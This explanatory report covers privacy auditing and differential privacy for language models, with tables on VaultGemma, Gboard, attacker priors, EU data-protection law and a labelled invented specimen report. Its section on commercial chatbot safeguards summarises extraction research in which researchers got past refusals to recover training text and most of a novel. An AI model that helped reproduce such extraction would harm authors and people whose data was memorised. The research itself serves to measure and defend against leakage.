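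#### Newer audits

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the claimed value. Its method keeps a numerical score for each canary, whereas earlier one-run methods reduced the evidence to a yes-or-no guess. The scores are sums of many noisy steps, so they nearly follow a bell curve. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8, the method gave a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. It requires access to every training step, so it does not help an auditor who has only the finished model.

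Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used more natural canaries. They had a language model write unusual emails by sampling at high temperatures, which makes improbable words more likely. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails and 3,000 of these canaries, and held out another 3,000 as controls. In their reconstruction test, the attacker gets the first 50 tokens of a canary and tries to recover the next ten. The score is the number of successes on the inserted canaries minus those on the controls, so predictable endings do not count as leakage.

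Canaries made of very unusual text were easiest to detect by membership inference, while those made of more ordinary text were easiest to reconstruct. A text can therefore look safe in one test but not the other, and a membership audit does not identify the secrets an extraction attacker is most likely to recover.

All these methods insert canaries during training. Adding canaries to a model that has already been trained would require expensive retraining, so *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* instead uses random strings that occur naturally in training data, such as hashes.

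#### Audited epsilon and an attacker's gain

An audited ε cannot replace the guaranteed one in a calculation of what an attacker might gain. Suppose a developer has proved that ε is at most 4 for replacing one record, and an audit finds a lower limit of 1. For the most common password, with a prior of 0.185, an ε of 1 would limit the attacker's posterior to 38 percent, but the proof allows up to 93 percent. The audit does not rule out the higher figure, because a stronger audit of the same model might find a lower limit of 3.

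## What deployed language models lack that the census release had

Swanberg and colleagues knew the ε of the GPT-2 models they attacked and the prior probability of every secret, but someone testing a commercial chatbot usually knows neither. Kazan and Reiter's audit also relied on each person having one record, on a short list of possible counts, and on published numbers that never change. Deployed language models rarely meet these conditions, although most of the conditions have partial substitutes.

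### Known noise

The Census Bureau published its noise distribution and its value of ρ, so Kazan and Reiter could write down a formula for the probability of every possible release. Most developers train language models without differential privacy, and no comparable formula exists for those models.

Testers can only attack a deployed language model and count what leaks, which gives a lower bound on the risk. Swanberg and colleagues point out that researchers often tune the best attacks to one training method or dataset, so published results offer little guidance about other models. Swanberg and colleagues also write that, in practice, the findings become rules of thumb, such as keeping ε at 10 or below.

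Training a language model with DP restores an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, but it doesn't give someone who reads the model's reply a formula for calculating the ratio. The landlord has such a formula for the census release and can calculate from a block count of 4 that the ratio is 2.00.

### Models with a guarantee

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement calls it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, very roughly 780 words.

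This is strong protection for a single sequence. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, with a noise level σ of 0.614. With these values, the earlier formula for exp(D₂) gives an upper bound of about 1.002 on the average posterior-to-prior ratio for an attacker who wants to know whether a particular sequence was in the data.

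Google repeated its Gemma 3 memorization test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found no exact or approximate matches. The earlier Gemma models in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, had detectable memorization rates.

The protection came at a considerable cost in quality. The table gives scores on three standard tests, where higher is better.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without DP | GPT-2 1.5B, without DP |
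|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the overall level at that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

Training with differential privacy (DP) reduces factual accuracy in particular. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the Gemma models trained without DP.

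They also fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on recent Wikipedia articles. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 percent of the model's claims on AI topics were correct. The figure was 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with DP at ε = 16, and 31.6 percent at ε = 8, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain on these topics.

#### Fine-tuning with DP

Fine-tuning a model with DP takes much less compute than training a whole model with DP. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow that companies can use to fine-tune a model on their own data with the software library behind VaultGemma. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

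If the original model had memorized someone's phone number from the web, private fine-tuning would not erase it. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, especially when anyone can download the weights and search them for memorized text.

#### Keyboard models

Among DP-trained language models, those in phone keyboards have probably been in everyday use the longest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported training and deploying more than twenty of them for Gboard, Google's keyboard app. These models suggest the next word and correct typing errors.

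*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for Gboard. Phones encrypt their data before uploading it, and only programs listed in a public log can process it, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Outsiders can inspect those programs to check that they add the promised noise. The protection depends partly on the hardware, which has known security limitations.

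In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model with a ρ of 0.215 worked about as well as the existing model, which had a ρ of 0.641. Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. The old system chose from whichever phones were available, so one phone could take part in as many as eight of 5,000 training rounds. The new system collects the data first and can limit each phone to three widely spaced rounds, which reduces the noise needed for a given ρ.

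The next table converts these guarantees to ε at a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰.

| Release | ε | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2.0 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Gboard English model, new system | 4.7 | One device |
| Gboard English model, old system | 8.3 | One device |
| 2020 census, counts of people | 17.9 | One person's record |

VaultGemma has the lowest ε but may not protect a person best, because its ε applies to a single sequence and someone may have written, or appear in, hundreds of them. The Gboard models are tiny by current standards. Daly and colleagues had used the new system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

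### One person in many sequences

A guarantee for one record also implies a weaker guarantee, called group privacy, for a group of records. Under pure DP, removing each record can multiply the likelihood ratio by at most e^ε, so the guarantee for a group of k records is kε.

Under zCDP, the ρ for a group of k records is k² times the ρ for one. The k records can shift the result k times as far as one record can, and with Gaussian noise, ρ is proportional to the square of the shift. For example, under the new Gboard guarantee, a person who types on three devices has a ρ of 9 × 0.215, or about 1.9. At the same δ, ε more than triples, from 4.7 to about 15.3.

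VaultGemma's guarantee weakens quickly when a secret is repeated. Suppose an attacker knows all the training text except the last seven digits of a phone number, so the prior probability of the right number is one in ten million. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to replacing one training sequence with a blank, or a blank with a sequence. Changing one possible phone number into another takes both steps for each sequence that contains it, so ε is 4 for one sequence, 8 for two, and so on.

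| Sequences containing the number | ε for the number | Attacker's highest chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 in a million |
| 2 | 8 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 47% |
| 5 | 20 | 98% |

These limits leave out δ, which grows with the number of sequences but adds less than one percentage point for up to five. For seven sequences, the general formula gives a δ above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A calculation designed for this training run might give lower limits. A real attacker would also know far less about the training data than these limits assume.

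Repetition was common in VaultGemma's training data. Google sampled documents from some sources more than once, up to seven times. The report states that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. The software also packed text into fixed-length sequences, so a long document could span several units even if it appeared only once.

#### A test on repeated text

Google drew the samples for its memorization test uniformly from its sources, so most probably came from text that appears only once. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The table shows how often each model completed a passage exactly.

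| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, without DP | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, without DP | 10.7% | not reported |

This does not contradict Google's guarantee, which allows a great deal of leakage from text that occurs five or more times. DP still seems to have helped, since VaultGemma's rate was about 30 percent lower than those of the other two models. But Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorize more, so DP may not account for the whole difference between their rates.

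The experiment also has no matched non-members, so predictable text may account for some of the completions, but it can't account for all of them. In one case VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of digits and letters that looks random, and produced the second half correctly. A random guess would succeed about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 simple requests for contact details to VaultGemma, using common first names. They matched details in two of the replies to real people through web searches. They do not treat this as proof of memorization, because they could not check whether those details were in the training data.

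A language model cannot learn anything without some leakage from repeated text. Ramesh and colleagues found that a DP-trained model learned a fact only if it occurred several times in the training data. DP-SGD treats a private phone number that appears on fifty web pages the same way as a public fact that appears on fifty.

#### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, or deleting repeated text before training, addresses the problem directly. If a phone number appears only once, a sequence-level guarantee covers it fully. But removing duplicate documents may leave passages that recur in otherwise different documents.

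In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the Pile with versions trained on a deduplicated Pile. They generated a billion tokens from each and searched for 50-token stretches that matched known training text. The ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model produced about 1.28 million distinct matches, and the deduplicated version produced 1.31 million. Deduplication did not usefully reduce the total, though it may have changed which texts leaked.

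#### Protecting a person instead of a sequence

The other reply is to choose a larger privacy unit. User-level DP limits the effect of everything one person contributed, and the Gboard guarantee does nearly the same for each device. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a 2025 guide to generating synthetic data, recommends units at least as large as a user whenever possible and also describes units that cover a whole organisation.

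Developers often choose a smaller unit anyway. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a privacy guarantee for single prompts, and notes that a person who contributes several prompts has only group privacy. If the prompts are confidential, it recommends a unit that matches the people at risk. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that protecting single examples can give a more useful model than protecting users, at least when each user contributes few examples or computing power is limited.

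User-level DP also requires a record of who contributed what. A keyboard app has this record because each phone uploads its own data, but a collection of web pages usually doesn't, and a page's author may not be the person whose secrets are on it.

If each email in a dataset belongs only to its sender, for example, a user-level privacy guarantee does not cover what other people write to or about someone. *How to DP-fy Your Data* therefore describes a form of user-level privacy in which one email can belong to several users.

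#### Correlated text

Even user-level differential privacy (DP) doesn't cover people who are mentioned in emails but not copied on them. Suppose ten colleagues write to one another about Maria's illness, each in different words. Deduplication leaves all ten emails in place because no two are alike. User-level DP limits what a model reveals about each colleague's emails, but the ten emails together may still reveal Maria's illness.

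Swanberg and colleagues say that differential privacy itself, not only their own bound, requires records to be independent. Census records are also correlated, since members of a household often share a race or ethnicity, so they differ from language-model training data in the degree of correlation.

Kifer and colleagues do not count an inference drawn entirely from other people's records as a privacy breach. That view works well for a study of smokers, which reveals a general fact, but is less convincing when the other people's records are ten emails about Maria that contain her secret. For text, the natural counterfactual would remove every passage about her, and no current guarantee for a large language model uses that kind of unit.

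### Secrets with no list of possible values

The landlord has only two possible counts to compare. A phone number also has a fixed, though long, list of possible values. But nobody can list everything a private letter might say about someone's health.

A model can also phrase the same secret in many ways. It might give a probability of 0.02 to "has Parkinson's disease", 0.01 to "was diagnosed with Parkinson's" and smaller probabilities to dozens of other phrases. A test for one exact phrase would miss most of what the model reveals.

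Swanberg and colleagues' bound partly avoids the problem because the analyst decides what counts as a correct guess. For Maria, a guess could count as correct if it gives the right disease, in any words. The analyst then needs only the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the model, not a complete list. However, the bound still requires a DP guarantee.

Someone also has to estimate the probability that an outsider would guess the text without the model, and researchers often use another language model to do so. That estimate can be too high if the second model has seen the same data. Suppose an outsider would guess the missing name in an email correctly once in 1,000 attempts. A comparison model that has memorized the email gives the right name a probability of 1 in 20, and the model under test gives it 1 in 10. The posterior-to-prior ratio then appears to be 2, but it is 100 when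 calculated from the outsider's probability.

Swanberg and colleagues may have overestimated the priors for names in the Enron emails, because they used GPT-2 to estimate them. The emails had been public for years before GPT-2's release and could have been in its training data. An overestimated prior makes DP look less protective than it is, since DP's limit on the attacker's success rises with the prior. In a test that subtracts a baseline from measured leakage, the same error would make the model look safer than it is.

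Researchers can avoid contamination by controlling the data. Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J because its training data is public and contains nothing written after 2020, then fine-tuned it on articles created later. Furukawa and Oprea invented their users' personal details. A more general solution is to train a comparison model without the text being tested, as in counterfactual memorization, but this takes so much compute that it is practical only for small models and fine-tuning runs.

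### A release that changes

The Census Bureau added random noise to its counts once, so every download has the same numbers and an attacker can't average the noise away. A chatbot usually generates a new reply for each request, so an attacker can collect many replies to the same question.

Suppose a secret has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of appearing in each reply. The chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.1 percent for a user who sends 100 requests and 63 percent for an automated attack that sends 100,000. If the provider then adds a filter that blocks 99 percent of the leaks, another 100,000 requests would raise the attack's overall chance only to 63.6 percent. If the filter had been in place from the start, the first 100,000 requests would have had a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret.

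A leakage rate for a chatbot therefore applies to the number of requests and the version of the system tested. Making more requests can change which of two models appears to leak more. Nasr and colleagues found that Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct training text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but GPT-Neo overtook it as the number of requests grew.

VaultGemma's guarantee, in contrast, holds for any number of requests. The rise from 7.6 to 9.8 percent with five attempts is consistent with this, because the guarantee covers even an attacker who has the whole model.

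#### Safeguards on commercial chatbots

Without differential privacy, a provider can still train a chatbot to refuse requests for memorized text, or filter its replies. These measures reduce what ordinary users see but leave the memorized text in the model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model they had tested, but a different kind of request made it produce training text 150 times as often as in normal use. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200.

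In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models that had been through safety training. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. One of their attacks worked only on ChatGPT, but the general problem of training-data extraction remained.

The amounts can be very large for famous books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered almost word for word in their most successful run with each model.

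| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two models. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. Popular novels are also an extreme case of duplication because many copies and quotations circulate online, so the table is a poor guide to how much of a private letter would leak.

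A provider can change or withdraw a chatbot, whereas the Census Bureau cannot take back published counts. By the end of November 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. In December, Ahmed and colleagues found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems. A finding that such a procedure works on a system, or that it fails, can go out of date within months.

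Later training can also bring memorized text back. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compares how GPT-4o responded to a summary of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* before and after fine-tuning. The standard version wrote a passage that followed the summary in its own words, while the fine-tuned version reproduced substantial parts of the book word for word. A test of the standard version would have missed this text, but a customer who could fine-tune the model could have obtained it.

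Researchers who test open-weight models avoid these problems because they can keep an exact copy, read its probabilities and repeat one another's tests. Commercial services usually hide the probabilities, so a tester has to estimate p by sending many requests, and a p of one in a million is hard to distinguish from zero.

The training data of commercial models is usually secret too. Ahmed and colleagues therefore counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched a book's text, because matches that long are not coincidences. Their evidence about books is convincing, but the same standard could never confirm the leak of a ten-digit phone number, which is too short to meet it.

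## Whether leakage estimates should include the attacker's knowledge

For a short secret such as a phone number, a leakage rate means little without an estimate of how often an attacker could guess the number anyway. That estimate depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows, and researchers disagree about whether a privacy report should rely on those assumptions.

### The case for stating a prior

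It is hard to tell from ε alone how likely a particular harm is. In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released artificial records modelled on about 166,000 births from 2014, with an ε of 9.98. Each record gives the birth month, the mother's age, how many births she has had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) report in *Attaxonomy* that the designers kept ε below 10 because that was in the middle of the range for earlier releases, which involved very different kinds of data.

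Suppose this guarantee covers replacing one record with another. By Swanberg and colleagues' formula, an attacker with a 1 in 12 chance of guessing a baby's birth month could be right more than 99.9 percent of the time after seeing the release, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on that harm. The same ε would limit the success rate of an attacker with a one in a million chance of guessing the whole record to about 2 percent at most.

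An attacker's prior also varies from target to target. An audit that plants only random numbers in the training data would miss the risk to people with common passwords, for whom Swanberg and colleagues found much weaker limits.

Another argument is that managers and officials who approve a release understand probabilities better than ε. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Comment on “NIST SP 800-226”*, cite evidence that people find privacy parameters hard to interpret, and recommend explaining them by giving the success rates of specific attacks. Kulynych and colleagues add that an international standard and European guidelines on medicines already describe privacy risk in terms such as re-identification.

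This evidence shows that ε confuses people, but it does not show that they would interpret a prior and a posterior correctly. A report that gives both probabilities at least lets readers calculate the difference and the ratio between them.

### The case against

Nobody knows everything attackers know today, let alone what they will learn later. Charest and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*, value differential privacy for guarantees that "do not depend on unverifiable assumptions". Assumptions about an attacker's prior are usually unverifiable.

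Suppose a developer publishes a model with ε = 4 for replacing one record, and assumes that attackers don't know the last four digits of a customer's phone number. An attacker then has at most a 0.5 percent chance of correctly inferring the full number. A year later, a shop accidentally exposes the same customers' numbers with only the last two digits hidden. The maximum chance rises to 36 percent, although the model has not changed, and the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

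An organisation can also make the risk look smaller by choosing a convenient attacker. The table shows the limits for three possible attackers, again with ε = 4.

| Assumed baseline | Highest success rate | Gain in percentage points | Success rate divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.54% | 0.5 | 54 |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 76 | 8.6 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 4.9 | 1.05 |

The gain looks small if we assume an ignorant attacker, though the ratio is high. Both look small if we assume an attacker who already knows almost everything, so a company could argue that its customers' details were mostly public anyway and report almost no added risk.

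Even an honest auditor can report a precise but wrong figure by misjudging what attackers already know. Suppose a model reveals the right detail for 100 of 5,000 people, a success rate of 2 percent. The auditor assumes that attackers without the model would have a baseline success rate of 0.1 percent, and reports that the model makes them 20 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 24. If the true baseline is 0.5 percent, the ratio is only 4. The interval accounts for chance in which people were tested, but not for error in the assumed baseline.

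Swanberg and colleagues warn that their own bounds could lead to "false confidence or policy misuse." Because the bounds can show a lower risk than the worst case for membership inference, practitioners might use them to justify weaker protection. For example, a developer could point out that an ε of 17.8 is enough to protect a random nine-digit number, then use that ε to train a model on messages that also contain passwords. Swanberg and colleagues stress that the bounds rest on strict assumptions that do not always hold.

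These objections are strongest when a DP guarantee exists, because the developer can then report a limit that doesn't depend on a prior. Someone still has to decide whether that limit is low enough, as the designers of the Israeli release did by looking at earlier releases.

Most deployed language models have no such guarantee, and any test of them gives the simulated attacker some knowledge through the prompt. If a report leaves out what the attacker was assumed to know, its estimate still depends on that assumption, but readers will find it harder to notice and challenge. For these models, the case for stating what the attacker knows is much stronger than the case against.

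### Limits for every baseline

When a model does have a DP guarantee, its developer can avoid choosing a prior by reporting the limit for every possible baseline. For many training methods, this takes only one number, according to Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a guest post on privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines's blog. The post summarises a position paper for a 2026 conference.

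The number, μ, comes from Gaussian differential privacy, a special case of f-DP. It is defined by a task in which an attacker sees a number drawn from one of two bell curves and must say which curve it came from. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, but one is centred on 0 and the other on μ. If a training method satisfies μ-Gaussian DP, detecting a person's record is at least as hard as this task. When μ is 0, the curves are identical and the attacker can only guess.

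Comparing even two simple releases by a single pair of ε and δ each can be misleading. As Kulynych points out, Gaussian noise that gives ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ provides less privacy than Gaussian noise that gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The order is clear from their μ values, which are about 1.31 and 1.26 respectively.

The post also describes a DP-SGD training run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, for which μ is 1.57. The next table applies the rule that success is at most 1 − f(baseline) to both descriptions of this run.

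| Baseline | Limit from the pair of ε and δ | Limit from μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1.6% |

The training and the noise are the same in both columns. The limits from μ are lower because one pair of ε and δ leaves out most of what the developer can prove about the run. A reader who disagrees with the developer about what attackers know can look at another row.

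Kulynych recommends reporting μ only when it closely matches the exact curve, and measures the mismatch with a quantity called regret. For this run, regret is 0.1 percent for μ and 21 percent for the pair. Some methods, including randomized response, don't fit a Gaussian curve well and need a different summary.

A developer who wants a single risk figure can report the risk at the worst baseline. The largest advantage in this run is 57 percentage points, for an attacker whose success rate could rise from 22 to 78 percent. The worst baseline would be different for a ratio or for scaled advantage, so the report also has to name the measure.

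### Named attackers

A curve covers every baseline, but readers may not know which baseline applies to a jealous former partner or a data broker. The census audit dealt with this by describing particular people, such as the landlord. Cummings and colleagues' taxonomy turns such descriptions into a checklist with three roles:

- The crafter sets up the situation. This covers where the data come from, what the privacy unit is, and whether the attacker is after one particular person or anyone at all.
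- The attacker has some knowledge of the population and of the dataset, some level of access to the release, and a goal, such as inferring one attribute or reconstructing a record.
- The evaluator decides how to measure success and what baseline to compare it with. The baseline is usually an attacker with the same knowledge who never sees the release.

Cummings and colleagues apply the checklist to the Israeli birth data and describe three attackers, all of whom can also read the birth statistics that the government publishes without noise.

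| Attacker | Knowledge of individual births | Possible goal |
|---|---|---|
| One of Israel's four health organisations | Complete records for its own members | Reconstruct the records of other people |
| A chain of baby shops | Birth dates and babies' sex, inferred from purchases | Learn how many children a customer has had |
| A curious neighbour or journalist | None | Learn about one mother, or about anyone in the data |

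The checklist also includes the privacy unit. A mother who gave birth in both January and December 2014 has two records in the data. If the guarantee covers one birth at ε = 9.98, the ε for her two records together is 19.96.

Cummings and colleagues did not carry out the attacks, so their analysis doesn't show whether an ε of 9.98 was low enough. They suggest that the designers could have calculated or simulated each attack and shown the results to the people affected before choosing ε. A list of attackers can omit an important one, and an organisation might do this on purpose. Even so, an outsider can more easily notice that the health organisations are missing from a report than that a prior of 0.001 should have been 0.02.

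A privacy guarantee against a weak attacker may not hold against a strong one. Cummings and colleagues define protection against an attacker like the curious neighbour, who knows how characteristics are distributed in the population but has none of the records. They prove that any protection against Balle and colleagues' strong attacker also works against this weaker one, and give a counterexample to the reverse. A developer who set the noise to protect only against the neighbour could leave people exposed to a health organisation. It is therefore safer to choose a DP guarantee that covers all attackers and use specific attackers to explain what it means.

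#### Guidelines on privacy claims

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. It puts ε and the privacy unit at the top, the correctness of the algorithms and the security of the system below them, and the query model and threat model near the bottom. The threat model sets out whom the organisation trusts. Each part depends on those beneath it, so a very low ε gives little protection if someone can steal the original data.

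According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but the effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation. It also cautions that two guarantees with the same ε and δ aren't directly comparable if their privacy units differ. In a comment on the draft, Cummings and colleagues asked for a worked case study that connects ε to attacks. They feared that organisations might otherwise use differential privacy to "privacy wash" their systems, or appear to protect people without doing so.

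NIST released the final version, with more precise wording, in March 2025. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said there was "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations must decide each time they use the method.

Many organisations don't publish enough for an outsider to check that decision. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *We Need a Standard* that public uses of differential privacy often don't disclose the full guarantee, and they worked with experts to design a standard privacy label. A label could prevent the confusion over units and δ, but it would also need to describe attackers for readers to learn the chance of a particular harm.

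### Legal tests that depend on the attacker

Some regulators already consider what an attacker knows. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong incentive to argue that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, explained when regulators should accept that argument.

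The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. These include any additional information a person may have, the cost of getting more, and the available technology.

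These factors correspond roughly to the prior and the query budget in a leakage test. They mean that the same model could pass in one setting and fail in another. For example, the EDPB expects regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and a model that only a company's employees can use.

A leakage test designed for this purpose would differ from most published ones in two ways. First, it would have to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. If a model reliably reveals one customer's address and nobody else's, an average over 100,000 customers would hide the problem. Second, it would have to count inaccurate personal data, which the EDPB notes attackers may extract because a model infers details statistically. Most extraction tests count only correct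 answers.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". Its test is how likely extraction is, not how far that likelihood exceeds a baseline, so it is closer to the absolute risk that Hotz and colleagues defended against Jarmin and colleagues. A regulator would still need a baseline to tell whether a correct phone number came from the training data or a lucky guess.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which assumes a reasonably competent attacker who starts with no knowledge of the target but is willing to search public sources and ask questions. Using a standard attacker makes it harder for an organisation to choose one that makes its release look safe. But the landlord and the clinic worker know far more than this intruder, so a release could pass the test and still expose people to someone who already knows a lot about them.

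#### Whose knowledge counts

The EU's highest court ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so linking a comment to its author required additional information.

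The court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data in every case or for every person. If Deloitte could not identify who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the court held that the agency should have told people in advance that it would share their comments. That duty depended on whether the agency, not Deloitte, could identify the writers when it collected the comments.

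The case was about written comments, not AI models, but it shows that assessors have to choose whose knowledge matters, and that the right choice depends on which legal duty applies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not have counted as personal data for everyone merely because one organisation could identify the person, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the proposed definition in February 2026, as Kaufmann's *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

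The Council of the EU, where member states negotiate legislation, then removed the change from its draft. In comments that March (Council of the EU, 2026), Austria welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue work on a new one. The draft still described some information as personal only for third parties with the means to identify someone.

A compromise text of May 21 also left out the new definition, and the proposal was still before the Council in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). At that point the law had not changed, so the court's interpretation still applied.

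### A specimen report

The example below combines a DP guarantee, three named attackers and a control group. The company, model and numbers are invented, except for the limits on the attackers' success, which follow from the invented μ.

An energy supplier has fine-tuned a customer-service model on messages from 200,000 customers. It tests whether attackers can learn customers' phone numbers.

| Item | Invented entry |
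|---|---|
| Privacy unit | All messages from one customer |
| Guarantee | μ = 1, for an attacker with the model's parameters and unlimited queries |
| Largest possible advantage | 38 percentage points, at a baseline of 31% |
| People tested | 2,000 customers in the training data and 2,000 controls whose messages the model never saw |
| Query budget | 1,000 requests per person, followed by one guess |
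| Access in the test | Text replies only, from the version released to customers |
| Not covered | Numbers that appear in other customers' messages, and anything the original model learned before fine-tuning |

The results for each attacker are as follows.

| Invented result | Stranger | Buyer of a leaked list | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Name and area code | Name and all but the last two digits | Two possible numbers, equally likely |
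| Baseline | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 50% |
| Success rate for customers | 0% | 3.0% | 54% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0–0.2% | 2.3–3.8% | 52–56% |
| Success rate for controls | 0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| Success rate divided by baseline | Too few successes to estimate | 3.0 | 1.08 |
| Highest success rate the guarantee allows | 0.0013% | 9.2% | 84% |

The attacks do no better than the baseline on the controls, so general patterns in phone numbers don't explain the successes with customers.

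The test on its own is almost useless for estimating the risk from the stranger. Zero successes among 2,000 people is consistent with a success rate thousands of times the baseline, whereas the guarantee limits the rate to about 13 in a million. For the buyer of the leaked list, the attack achieved about a third of the success rate the guarantee allows, so a better attack might reveal more. If another leak exposed one more digit of each number, the buyer's baseline would rise to 10 percent, and the company could calculate the new limit, 39 percent, without running another test.
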